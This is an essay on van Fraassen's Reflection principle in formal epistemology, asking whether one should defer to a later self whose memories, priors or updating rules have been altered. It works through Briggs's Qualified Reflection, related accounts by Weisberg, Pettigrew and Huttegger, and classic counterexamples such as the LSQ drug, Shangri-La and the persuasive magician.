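# Does the Reflection principle apply when the future self is a modified copy?

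## What does the Reflection principle say, and what is a modified future self?

The Reflection principle is a proposed rule of rational belief, debated mainly in the philosophy of probability. It requires, roughly, that people trust their later selves and bring their present opinions into line with those they expect to hold later. By this principle, a woman who is sure that tomorrow evening she will think rain very likely should think it very likely already. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed the principle in the 1984 article "Belief and the Will".

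The advice looks sensible if tomorrow's opinion will come from a better look at the sky, but much less so if it will come from a drug. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) defended the principle against critics whose examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses. He foresees that while the sirens sing he will believe that steering for the rocks leads to peace and happiness. He does not start believing this in advance, and he seems to have no reason to. A modified copy raises the same difficulty in a sharper form. The later thinker developed from the present one and may well remember being that thinker, but something has since altered its memory, starting assumptions or way of reasoning.

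### Credence and learning

Most of the debate concerns credences, or degrees of belief. An agent's credence in a proposition ranges from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If a forecaster has no idea whether it will rain tomorrow, then Cr0(A) = 0.5, where A is the proposition that it will rain and Cr0 stands for her current credences. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) lists the usual rules for credences held at a single time: no credence is below 0, a necessary truth gets 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The forecaster must therefore also have a credence of 0.5 that it will not rain.

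She is about to consult an instrument that will show either a positive or a negative signal. "The signal is positive" and "the signal is negative" form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. She knows from the instrument's record that the signal is positive with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it is not.

That is enough to work out her conditional credence in rain given a positive signal. It equals her credence in both together divided by her credence in the signal: Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E). Her credence in rain with a positive signal is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and her credence in a dry day with a positive signal is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Her credence in a positive signal is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and her credence in rain given a positive signal is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The same arithmetic gives 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for rain given a negative signal.

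Her conditional credence of 0.8 in rain given a positive signal is one she has now, before looking. It is not a prediction that her credence in rain will be 0.8 if the signal is positive. The statistician Michael Goldstein, in *Temporal coherence*, explains a conditional credence as the fair price of a called-off bet, which here is a ticket on rain with the money back if the signal is negative. He adds that there is no obvious relationship between that price and the judgment she will make once she has seen the signal. People have second thoughts, or notice things they had not planned for.

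Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing stronger, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E. The forecaster who conditionalizes on a positive signal moves from 0.5 to 0.8. If she also sees the gardener's hose spraying the instrument, she has learned something stronger than that the signal was positive, and 0.8 is no longer the right credence.

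### From deference to Reflection

Someone who knows nothing about the weather might defer to the forecaster. He can do this without knowing what she thinks, as long as his credence in rain is 0.8 on the supposition that hers is 0.8, and likewise for any other value. In general, to defer to a person about A is to have credence r in A conditional on that person's having credence r in A. Briggs, following Gaifman, uses "expert" for the person one defers to.

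Reflection is deference to oneself at a later time. With Cr1 for the agent's later credences, van Fraassen's 1984 formula is

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

where r stands for some particular number, such as 0.8, to which the agent gives a non-zero chance of being her later credence. The forecaster satisfies it, provided she is sure she will read the signal correctly and conditionalize on it. Her later credence will then be 0.8 in exactly the cases where the signal is positive. Supposing that her later credence is 0.8 comes to the same thing as supposing a positive signal, and on that supposition her present credence in rain is indeed 0.8. The case of 0.2 and a negative signal works the same way.

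An agent who is certain what her later credence will be should, under Reflection, have that credence already. More often she is uncertain, and then the principle yields an average. Her possible later credences form a partition, so the law of total probability applies: a credence in A is the sum, over the members of a partition, of the credence in each member times the credence in A given that member. Here that means

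Cr0(A) = Σ Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r)

with the sum running over the possible values of r. Reflection allows one to replace the last factor by r, which leaves

Cr0(A) = Σ Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × r.

The right-hand side is the agent's expected future credence, which is the average of the values her credence might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her present credence equals this average. For the forecaster, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. She is certain that her credence will move by 0.3, but she thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely.

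Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, give this derivation and credit the averaged form to Goldstein, who published it in 1983, a year before van Fraassen's article, along with a related condition of Glenn Shafer's. Goldstein's title, "The Prevision of a Prevision", uses Bruno de Finetti's word for expectation. *Superconditioning* (2024) also introduces Reflection through the average, and proves that one can model a shift from a prior to a set of possible later credences as conditionalization exactly when a general form of Reflection connects them.

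For a single proposition, though, matching the expected later credence is a weaker requirement than Reflection. Suppose a hypnotist will toss a fair coin tonight and leave the forecaster with credence 0.9 in rain if it lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence is 0.5, the same as her present credence. But her later credence will be 0.9 only if the coin lands heads, which has nothing to do with the weather. Her present credence in rain, conditional on her later credence being 0.9, is still 0.5, while Reflection requires 0.9. So a modification can make the later self a bad guide without changing the expected credence.

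Many people have no exact credences to average, so van Fraassen's 1995 paper gives a looser version that covers them, the General Reflection Principle. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they think they may hold at the later time. His example is a weather forecaster, Piero, who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight using a written manual. Suppose the manual will lead to a figure below 20 per cent by morning, whatever data arrive overnight. Piero's evening forecast is then plainly not the best available estimate of his morning one, and one can find this fault without waiting to see whether it rains. Van Fraassen derives the 1984 formula from this looser principle for agents who have exact credences and know what they are.

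### A constraint on present beliefs

Both sides of Reflection concern the agent's current state. It relates what she thinks about rain to what she thinks she will later think about rain, and it doesn't specify how she should change her mind when the later time comes. Fuchs and Schack quote Shafer making a similar point, that the concern is with what a person believes about how her beliefs will change, not with how they should or will change.

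Fuchs and Schack illustrate the gap with a physicist who measures the polarization of 4,000 photons from a device he built and records the results as zeros and ones. At the start he judged that the order of the results would not matter. About half are ones, so conditionalization leaves his probability close to 0.5 for the next digit. Then he notices that his string matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he wants to assign probability 0.99 to the next digit matching too. They argue that he can do so without incoherence. He departs from conditionalization, but Reflection concerns what he believed beforehand about his later credences, and he had presumably never considered this possibility.

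The principle also doesn't specify how to repair a violation. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 today while expecting, on average, to give it 0.6 tomorrow has violated Reflection. She could fix this by raising today's probability, changing how she plans to read the instrument, or reconsidering how likely each signal is. Van Fraassen advised Piero to rewrite the manual.

Goldstein argues from an asymmetry that opinions one does not yet hold can have authority over those one holds now. Today's judgment cannot bind tomorrow's, because tomorrow may bring information or insight that nobody foresaw. But if I already know what I will judge tomorrow, the new insight behind that judgment is no longer a reason to hold back from adopting it today. I can still hold back if I distrust my later judgment. Goldstein sees no contradiction in Doctor Jekyll thinking that his judgments as Mister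 Hyde will be inferior to his own.

The principle Goldstein builds on this argument is therefore modest. If you are sure you will later prefer one gamble to another, you should not strictly prefer the other now. Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, offer it as a prescription for situations where one judges it applicable and deny that it is a fundamental condition of rationality. They name personality change and forgetting as grounds for setting it aside. Van Fraassen makes the stronger claim that an opinion that violates Reflection is incoherent, in a sense he compares to the oddity of asserting "it will rain, and I do not believe that it will". In 1984 he argued for this by showing that the violator will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but by 1995 he no longer wished to rest the case on betting. Much of what follows depends on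 which of these two readings is right, because a modified copy is much like Hyde, whose personality differs from Jekyll's.

### How a later self can differ

An agent's later credence depends on her starting credences, her evidence, and the rule she uses to combine them. Each can change while the others stay the same.

If the forecaster gains true evidence and nothing else changes, as in her case so far, she has learned something. Learning in this sense doesn't always bring her closer to the truth. On one dry day in five, the instrument shows a positive signal and she becomes 0.8 confident of rain. Her evidence, that the signal was positive, is still true, and she has handled it properly.

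A forecaster can also lose evidence. If she sees the positive signal this evening and forgets it by morning, her credence will drop back to 0.5 without any error in her reasoning, and her present self will have been the better informed. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's principle as covering learning and other favourable changes, and adds a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

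Her prior credences may change without any evidence. Suppose someone interferes with the forecaster overnight so that she starts from a much higher credence in rain. If she then reads the instrument correctly and conditionalizes without error, her reasoning the next day would appear faultless when judged by her new priors. This category also includes what Briggs describes as changes in epistemic standards, where a person comes to count different things as good reasons, at least when those changes result from immersion or pressure rather than argument.

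The modification may instead change how the forecaster updates on evidence. She keeps her memories and her prior of 0.5, but now over-reacts to a positive signal or ignores signals altogether. An outside observer could in principle detect this fault by comparing her beliefs before and after the signal. This comparison would not reveal a tampered prior.

Duplication is a different sort of change. If two people wake tomorrow, each with the forecaster's memories of today, they may disagree even if both have learned only true things and reasoned well. The phrase "my later credence" then no longer refers to a single number. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues, partly from puzzle cases about personal identity, that for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times does not differ importantly from the relation between two people. He would therefore give little weight to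 the question of which of the two is really her. He concludes that both conditionalization and Reflection, as usually understood, conflict with this view.

A modified copy is a later self or duplicate that comes from the agent's present state and whose memories, prior credences or way of updating have changed through something other than learning. A duplicate that nobody has tampered with is not a modified copy, though it raises other problems. Some changes leave no later opinions to defer to. Van Fraassen points out that a person who expects to be dead or in a coma satisfies Reflection trivially, because they will have no opinions then. He treats talking in one's sleep or repeating a torturer's dictation in much the same way, because neither expresses an opinion of one's own. He admits that the boundaries between cases are not sharp. Someone who speaks confidently of driving home after two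 bottles of Bordeaux is harder to classify, and a copy that reasons fluently from a doctored prior is harder still, because it certainly seems to have opinions.

These changes cause trouble because you can't tell from a credence alone how it arose. If the unmodified forecaster learns that she will give rain 0.8 tomorrow, she can infer a positive signal. Now suppose that someone is going to raise her prior credence in rain overnight to 16/17, about 0.94. After a *negative* signal, her later self will conditionalize correctly and arrive at exactly 0.8. If the forecaster knows about the tampering today and learns that she will give rain 0.8 tomorrow, she should give it 0.2 now.

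## When do the rules of probability require an agent to obey Reflection?

The rules for credences held at a single time do not require an agent to obey Reflection. A forecaster who gives rain 0.5 today and is certain that she will give it 0.9 tomorrow breaks none of these rules, because "I will be 0.9 confident of rain" is one more proposition she has a credence in. Deriving Reflection requires further assumptions about how today's credences are linked to tomorrow's. Briggs proves a restricted principle, Qualified Reflection, from one set of such assumptions.

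### Qualified Reflection

Briggs makes three idealizing assumptions. The agent introspects perfectly, so she is certain that her credence in A given B is r exactly when it is r. The propositions that might sum up everything she learns between now and the later time form a partition, B1, B2, … Bn. And she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. For such an agent Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r must hold, provided that for every B in the partition

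(i) she is certain that her credence in A given B will be the same later as it is now, or in symbols Cr0[Cr1(A | B) = Cr0(A | B)] = 1; and

(ii) She is certain that B will be true if she comes to be sure of it, or in symbols, Cr0(B | Cr1(B) = 1) = 1.

Condition (i) amounts to certainty that she will conditionalize. Once she is sure of B, her credence in A equals her credence in A given B. If that conditional credence hasn't changed, her new credence in A equals her old Cr0(A | B).

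The proof involves sums over pieces of evidence, so it helps to give the forecaster more than two that she might learn. Suppose the instrument prints its signal on white or yellow paper, at random and regardless of the weather. She might learn "positive on white", "positive on yellow", "negative on white" or "negative on yellow", and she gives each a credence of 0.25. Her credence in rain becomes 0.8 after either positive signal and 0.2 after either negative one.

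### The proof, line by line

The definition of conditional credence gives the opening line:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = Cr0(A & Cr1(A) = r) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r).

Next, Briggs splits the ways of arriving at r according to the evidence that leads there:

= Σ Cr0(A | Cr1(B) = 1) × Cr0(Cr1(B) = 1) / Σ Cr0(Cr1(B) = 1),

where both sums run over those B for which Cr1(A | B) = r. This line depends on the partition. The agent will become certain of exactly one B, so the cases don't overlap and none is missing. For the forecaster and r = 0.8 there are two cases, becoming certain of "positive on white" and becoming certain of "positive on yellow".

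Condition (ii) then lets one replace "she becomes certain of B" with "B is true". She will become certain of one member of the partition, that member will be true, and only one member can be true, so the two descriptions pick out the same situations:

= Σ Cr0(A | B) × Cr0(B) / Σ Cr0(B).

The sums still run over the B for which her *later* conditional credence is r. By condition (i), these are the same B for which her *present* conditional credence is r. Each Cr0(A | B) in the numerator is therefore r, and it comes out as a common factor:

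= r × Σ Cr0(B) / Σ Cr0(B) = r.

In the forecaster's case this is (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Perfect introspection matters in the last step, because she has to know which pieces of evidence she now takes to support rain to degree 0.8. The algebra doesn't use the assumption that conditionalization is the right rule. That assumption seems to matter because it allows a reasonable agent to be certain of condition (i).

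Setting the paper aside, suppose instead that the forecaster never misreads a positive signal but reads a quarter of negative ones as positive, with complete confidence each time. Her credence that she will become certain of a positive signal is now 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Her credence that this will happen and that it will also rain is 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.425. Her current credence in rain, conditional on her later giving it 0.8, should therefore be 0.425 / 0.625 = 0.68. Reflection fails because condition (ii) fails, even though she still conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of.

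With the tampered prior of 16/17, the proof fails at the step that uses condition (i). A negative signal will take her credence in rain to 0.8, whereas on her present credences a positive signal supports rain to that degree. The two sums therefore run over different evidence, so one cannot replace the other.

The partition assumption is easier to overlook. Suppose an assistant reads the instrument and phones the forecaster only if the signal is positive. If he doesn't phone, she fails to notice the silence and learns nothing. Her possible pieces of evidence are then "the signal is positive" and the empty evidence she has when she learns nothing. These don't exclude each other, because the empty evidence is compatible with a positive signal. She conditionalizes on true evidence in both cases, and her credence in rain either rises to 0.8 or stays at 0.5. But it will stay at 0.5 only if the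 signal is negative, so her current credence in rain, conditional on her later credence being 0.5, should be 0.2 rather than the 0.5 that Reflection requires. Uncertainty about the time can make evidence overlap in a similar way. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, argues that the betting theorems in favour of conditionalization also need possible pieces of evidence to exclude one another, and that one cannot relax this assumption.

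### Conditionalizing and expecting to conditionalize

In 1995, van Fraassen argued that anyone who changes her opinions only by conditionalization automatically satisfies his General Reflection Principle, which requires her present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she may come to have. Her later credence in A will be Cr0(A | E), where E is the evidence she receives. The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so by the law of total probability her present credence is a weighted average of her possible later credences and must lie within their range. Van Fraassen found it remarkable that critics of Reflection had not already raised the same objections against conditionalization.

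Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this derivation and argues that neither principle entails the other. As Briggs reports the objection, van Fraassen conflates the opinions an agent might actually reach with the opinions she *thinks* she might reach. His averaging argument concerns the opinions she might actually reach, while General Reflection concerns those she thinks she might reach, since van Fraassen's wording includes the qualification "as far as my present opinion is concerned".

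The forecaster can conditionalize and still violate Reflection. Suppose she will in fact conditionalize tomorrow, but a colleague has falsely convinced her that someone has drugged her tea and that she will wake up with a credence of 0.95 in rain whatever the instrument shows. Her present credence of 0.5 lies between the two she might actually reach, 0.8 and 0.2, but she thinks she can only reach 0.95, so she violates Reflection. In the opposite case, she is certain tonight that she will conditionalize, and so satisfies Reflection, but in the morning she sees a positive signal, panics and goes to 0.95. She then violates conditionalization, but her credences tonight still satisfied Reflection.

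An agent therefore needs some knowledge of herself before conditionalization bears on Reflection. Weisberg has a positive result close to Briggs's. It assumes perfect introspection, the partition and condition (i), and also that the agent is certain she will still introspect perfectly at the later time. Briggs describes Qualified Reflection as slightly stronger, because Weisberg's added assumption entails condition (ii) but is not entailed by it. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, which studies agents who may lose track of time, accepts van Fraassen's argument as applied to an agent who has a fixed set of possible worlds and conditions on evidence. It extends the argument to agents who always know the time and forget nothing. This is compatible with Weisberg's objection as long as the only later opinions possible in the model are those the agent herself takes to be possible.

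### Trusting oneself without perfect access

The intuitive case for Reflection is that someone who expects to reason well and gain information should respect the result. This reasoning doesn't seem to depend on whether she can identify her own credences without error. Bronfman therefore objects to basing Reflection on perfect introspection and proposes replacing that assumption with self-trust. Self-trust is a formally weaker assumption, and Bronfman argues that it also leads to a better version of the intuitive argument.

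Self-trust can be written as Reflection with the later time set to now: Cr0(A | Cr0(A) = r) = r. Briggs notes that perfect introspection entails this special case, but an agent can satisfy it without perfect introspection. For example, a forecaster might be unsure whether her own credence in rain is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and give these possibilities credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. She trusts herself if her credence in rain, conditional on each value, equals that value. Her overall credence in rain is then 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.5.

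This weak form of self-trust can replace introspection in Briggs's proof if it extends to conditional credences. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether her credence in rain given a positive signal is 0.75 or 0.85. On the supposition that her credence in rain will be 0.85 tomorrow, she can infer both that the signal is positive and that her credence in rain given a positive signal is 0.85. If she trusts her own assessment of evidence, her credence in rain on that supposition is 0.85. She must still expect to conditionalize on truths, but she no longer has to know in advance what credence she will have after each signal.

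### From a range of opinions to a rule for updating

General Reflection looks much weaker than the 1984 formula, but van Fraassen recovers the formula by applying the principle to expected values as well as to credences. Take a quantity q that is 0 unless the agent's later credence in A is x. If her later credence is x, then q is 1 − x if A is true and −x if A is false. Whatever her later credence turns out to be, her later expectation of q will be zero, because if she gives A exactly x, the possible gain and loss balance: x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0. Every opinion she may come to have about q is therefore the same, so her present expectation of q must also be zero. Writing L for "my later credence in A is x", this means

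(1 − x) × Cr0(A & L) − x × Cr0(not-A & L) = 0,

and rearranging gives Cr0(A | L) = x. The step from "she will give A exactly x" to "she will expect q to be zero" requires her to know at the later time what her credence is, so self-knowledge comes in here too.

In *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, Pettigrew (2020) defines Weak General Reflection, which requires an agent's present credence function to be a weighted average of the credence functions she might later have, with the same weights for every proposition. A strong form also requires every weight to be above zero. Even the weak form is stricter than van Fraassen's range condition applied to one proposition at a time. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in frost, and tomorrow she will be certain either that both will occur or that neither will. Both credences meet the range condition because they lie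 between 0 and 1, but no single pair of weights can produce both.

He aims to defend conditionalization without assuming that whatever one becomes certain of is true, an assumption that Michael Rescorla had found in the standard arguments. Let E1, …, En be mutually exclusive propositions, and suppose the agent plans to adopt a credence function c_j if she becomes certain of E_j. Her present credence in E_j is a weighted average of the credences that her planned functions give it. Since c_j gives E_j a credence of 1 and the others give it 0, the weight on c_j must equal Cr0(E_j). The same reasoning applied to "A and E_j" gives Cr0(A & E_j) = Cr0(E_j) × c_j(A), and dividing by Cr0(E_j) shows that c_j(A) must be Cr0(A | E_j). For the forecaster, the weight on her plan for a positive signal is 0.5 and her credence in rain and a positive signal together is 0.4, so she must plan to adopt a credence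 of 0.8 in rain. The derivation does not require that she will become certain of a positive signal only when there is one.

Reflection itself can still fail when an agent may learn something false. The forecaster who misreads a quarter of negative signals satisfies Pettigrew's principle, which requires only that her current credence in rain, 0.5, be some weighted average of her possible future credences, 0.8 and 0.2. Equal weights give 0.5, but she gives probability 0.625 to ending up at 0.8. She therefore violates the original Reflection principle, which requires the weights to match her credences about where she will end up. She can still plan to conditionalize without assuming that what she learns will be true, but her credence in rain now, on the supposition that she will give it 0.8, should be only 0.68.

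Pettigrew supports Weak General Reflection with a betting argument and an accuracy argument. The accuracy argument shows that if a present credence function is not an average of the possible later ones, then there are alternatives to all of them that are more accurate in total, however the world turns out. Suppose the forecaster gives rain 0.5 now and will certainly give it 0.95 tomorrow. One measure of a credence's inaccuracy is its squared distance from 1 if it rains and from 0 if it doesn't. On this measure, her two credences have a total inaccuracy of 0.2525 if it rains and 1.1525 if it stays dry. Two credences of 0.725 would have totals of about 0.151 and 1.051, which are lower in both cases. Pettigrew's theorem covers a broad class of inaccuracy measures, including this one.

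The argument shows that something is wrong with the present and future credences as a pair, but not which of them is at fault. Pettigrew relies on this when a drug causes the later credence. The two credences are then jointly irrational, as we would expect, but the person can keep her present one. He also considers a person whose evidence permits two credence functions, and who knows that stress inclines her to the more extreme one in the evening and rest to the milder one by morning. Both are rational and she learns nothing overnight, yet together they violate the principle. Pettigrew has no firm conviction about whether they are jointly irrational. This unresolved question matters for modified copies because a change of prior can replace one reasonable prior with another.

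### Learning without conditionalizing

The proofs given by Briggs and Weisberg depend on evidence that the agent can state as a proposition. Pettigrew means his averaging principle to apply more widely, for instance to someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight and shifts her opinion of its colour without becoming certain of anything. People also change their minds after thinking hard about a question, or after an experience they could not have described beforehand. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) calls such cases black-box learning, a term from Brian Skyrms, and assumes nothing about what happens inside the box. The agent considers only the credence that might come out of it, and treats that credence like the result of an experiment. Reflection then requires her present credence in a proposition A, given the output, to equal the output.

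Huttegger's argument for the condition is also about accuracy, but it relies on the agent's own expectations. In the hypnotist example, a coin toss determines whether the forecaster ends up with credence 0.9 or 0.1 in rain. She now expects that later credence to have a squared inaccuracy of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41. Replacing either output with 0.5 would lower this to 0.25. The replacement requires no information beyond the output, so it was already available to her, and an agent who cares about accuracy cannot regard the hypnotist's results as the best use of the information she has. When Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r holds, she expects no such replacement to do better.

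Suppose the hypnotist consults a weather instrument that is right nine times out of ten, instead of tossing a coin. He sets the forecaster's credence in rain to 0.9 if the instrument indicates rain and 0.1 if it doesn't, and she wakes up with the new credence and no memory of any evidence. If she trusts this arrangement beforehand, her credence in rain given a later credence of 0.9 is 0.9, the expected inaccuracy is 0.09, and she can't lower it by adjusting the new credence. Although she hasn't conditionalized on anything she could name, Huttegger's account allows a later self like this to count as having learned. He states that reflection principles apply to anticipated credences in general, including those that don't come from conditionalization. The agent updates *as if* she had conditioned on her own future opinion, and *Superconditioning* later made the link between Reflection and this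 kind of representation exact.

Huttegger's account is therefore more generous than Briggs's, though it gives the agent less guidance. Briggs derives deference to later credences from facts about evidence and updating. Huttegger shows that an agent who regards a coming change as epistemically rational is committed to Reflection, so if she violates Reflection, she can't regard the change that way. He does not say that she should repair the violation by altering her present beliefs. Nor does he think the change must always be avoided, since he counts forgetting as a kind of epistemic irrationality that may be perfectly sensible given the drawbacks of remembering. His theory also requires that the agent can already express the propositions about her later credences, so it does not cover a change that gives her concepts she now lacks.

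### Which conditions can a modified copy fail?

A copy with an altered prior generally fails condition (i), even if it conditionalizes correctly from then on, because the condition requires its conditional credences to match the original's. A copy also fails condition (i) if it responds to evidence differently or has had memories erased. For example, a copy that forgets this evening's positive signal goes back from a credence of 0.8 to 0.5. A copy with an implanted memory can fail condition (ii) while still meeting condition (i). It might be sure that the signal was positive when it was negative, but reason from there exactly as the original would have. If a copy cannot tell what time it is, or which of several copies it is, its possible evidence may not form a partition.

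Modifying the copy doesn't affect the original's access to her own present credences, so the introspection assumption, or Bronfman's self-trust in its place, can still hold. Weisberg's assumption about *later* introspection is more likely to fail, because the copy may be confused about its own opinions.

Conditions (i) and (ii) concern what the original believes about the copy, so Qualified Reflection can bind a forecaster who is certain that nobody will interfere with her, even if someone does so tonight. If she instead gives interference one chance in a hundred, the principle does not bind her, even if she sleeps undisturbed. When a condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but deference may still be correct. For example, the forecaster whose hypnotist consults the instrument expects to wake with a prior that violates condition (i), yet she should still give rain a probability of 0.9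 on the supposition that the copy will.

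## Which kinds of change in the future self break Reflection?

Critics of Reflection have collected cases in which deferring to one's later self looks plainly wrong. Briggs sorts them into six types and asks whether each meets the two conditions of Qualified Reflection: the agent is certain (i) that her conditional credences will not change and (ii) that anything she becomes sure of will be true.

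### Drugs, drink and forgetting

The best-known case comes from David Christensen. A drug called LSQ gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms, and you are certain that you will take it within the hour. Since you are certain that your credence will be 0.99, Reflection requires it to be 0.99 already. But taking LSQ is no evidence that you can fly. Christensen thinks the sane answer now is that you very probably can't, even supposing you will soon be almost sure you can.

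Which condition fails depends on how the drug works. If LSQ pushes your confidence above what your evidence supports, you violate condition (i). If it instead leaves your reasoning alone and plants a false belief that would justify the conclusion, condition (ii) fails, as it does for a copy with an implanted memory. In Briggs's version, you come to believe that God has announced that you can fly.

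A defender of Reflection could reply that the drugged person is somebody else. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, considers this reply for a person who will have ten drinks tonight and then be sure that she can drive safely, though she now thinks she will be wrong. If the drunk person is someone else, she will never have that later credence herself. The supposition that she will has probability zero, her credence conditional on it may be undefined, and Reflection makes no unreasonable demand. Maher calls this a desperate move, because it requires her to be certain that ten drinks would destroy her identity. The reply is less far-fetched for a heavily modified copy, but I doubt it would help much there either. Even if the copy is someone else, one can still ask what to believe about rain on the supposition that the copy gives it 0.8.

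Maher also has an argument against anyone willing to accept the odd result. A bookie offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $1 if you call it correctly and costs you $2 if you don't, so you would rather not bet now. A free, harmless drug will make you certain of one outcome, but you don't know which. If Reflection holds for this change, you should now believe that whichever outcome you become certain of will occur. You should then expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting, so rationality requires you to take it. In fact, the drug is no better than calling the toss at random, which loses 50 cents on average.

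Ordinary forgetting causes the same failure as LSQ. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and meatballs for dinner. You expect to forget this meal but to remember that you eat spaghetti at 10 per cent of your dinners. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.10, and under Reflection you should adopt that credence now, while you are still eating. Condition (i) fails because conditionalizing on anything you might learn later would leave you far more confident than 0.10. Even so, 0.10 is the credence that your later self's remaining evidence supports.

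In Frank Arntzenius's story about Shangri-La, the later self doesn't even lose a memory. Travellers may enter only if, once inside, they no longer know which way they came. The guardians toss a fair coin and take you by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If you go by the sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and you are on the mountain path, certain of where you are. Once you arrive, you will remember the mountains correctly, but you would have had such memories after either journey, so your credence in having come by the mountains will fall to 0.5. Reflection requires that, supposing you will have this later credence, you now be only 0.5 confident that you are in the mountains.

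Briggs treats this case as having the same structure as the spaghetti dinner. Your present credence in the mountains is 1 whatever else you might learn, but your later credence will be 0.5, so condition (i) fails. The case also shows that the possibility of tampering can damage trust in an unmodified self, because a copy that knows it might have been given false memories has reason to doubt its true ones.

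Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller should lose confidence. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, a talk about the case, addresses whether people should proportion their beliefs only to the evidence they have now or also to evidence they had earlier. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the story to argue that an agent's evidence does not depend only on how she currently is. She can keep a fact about the past as evidence and reason from it, without always having to infer it from how things now seem. If that applies to the mountain traveller, she may be entitled to stay certain after she arrives, and a traveller who expected to do so would satisfy Reflection. A traveller who expects her confidence to drop to 0.5 violates Reflection on either view, and she is right to, because she can see the mountains.

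### The persuasive magician

Maher's example of a magician, Persi, shows that Reflection can fail even when evidence, rather than drugs or memory loss, changes a person's mind. You are 90 per cent certain that Persi knows how a coin toss will come out, but he is so eloquent that after talking to him you will be completely certain of whatever he tells you. Reflection requires your current credence in heads to be 1 on the supposition that you will be certain of heads. Maher puts the right figure at 0.9. Briggs puts it at 0.95, because Persi will guess correctly half the time if he doesn't know.

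You learn something true from Persi, that he said "heads", but you give it too much weight, so condition (i) fails. Briggs adds a version in which Persi speaks faster when he is guessing. You will then respond correctly to a slow report, but you will also believe a quick one, which you now regard as worthless. Condition (i) still fails, even though you expect to mishandle only quick reports and to hear them rarely.

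Whether to undergo a change is a separate question from whether to defer to its result, so it can still be sensible to talk to Persi. Maher, using his own figure and the same bet as before, calculates an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, compared with nothing if you stay away. You would do at least as well to hear Persi's report and believe it only to degree 0.9, but you can't. Maher proves that, other things being equal, an agent never does better by undergoing a change that violates Reflection than by undergoing one that satisfies it. Here other things are not equal, because the overconfidence comes with useful information. They would also not be equal if a drug could make you certain that pigs can fly and a superior being gave eternal bliss to everyone who was certain of it.

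The Persi example also helps show that the cause of a change in belief doesn't settle whether to defer to your future self. If Persi can make the coin land as he likes and will truthfully tell you what he has chosen, you learn the outcome by asking him, and Reflection holds. If he has no idea how it will land but is just as eloquent, Reflection fails, although testimony causes the change in both cases. Maher also reverses the drug case by supposing that a benevolent genie will make the coin match whatever the drug leads you to believe. Reflection then holds even though the drug caused the belief.

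Maher concludes that regarding a possible change as a learning experience is the same thing as satisfying Reflection with respect to it. Like Huttegger's account, this covers learning by thought alone, such as working out the square root of 289. It also allows for partial learning. For example, after taking the ordinary coin drug, you would have learned that you took it, but not how the coin will land.

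On this view, though, limiting Reflection to learning experiences doesn't rescue it. If "learning" means change with a certain kind of cause, such as testimony, the eloquent but ignorant Persi is still a counterexample. If it means change for which Reflection holds, the restricted principle can't be violated and gives no guidance. Qualified Reflection avoids the second problem, because one can state its conditions without mentioning Reflection. But it doesn't cover the genie's drug or the hypnotist who consults an instrument.

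### The small-town scientist

One supposed counterexample, which Briggs adapts from Bovens's *P and I Will Believe that Not-P* (1995), turns out differently from the others. A scientist at a small-town university has what she considers strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their supposed discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. She therefore suspects that her own credence in the hypothesis will soon be 0.01. Reflection requires her present credence, conditional on this happening, to be 0.01 as well, and the more likely she thinks it is, the lower her overall credence must be. This can seem wrong, because she only expects evidence against her hypothesis and doesn't yet have it, so it seems she should stand by the hypothesis until the evidence arrives.

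Briggs thinks the agent should obey Reflection. The agent expects to learn only truths and to conditionalize on them, so both conditions hold. Her *current* evidence may be misleading, but that gives her no reason to distrust her later judgment. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that her credence in a hypothesis will drop to 0.01 and a 0.2 chance that it will rise to 0.95. Her present credence should then be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198. If it is 0.9 instead, she is confident in the hypothesis while expecting that good evidence will probably count strongly against it.

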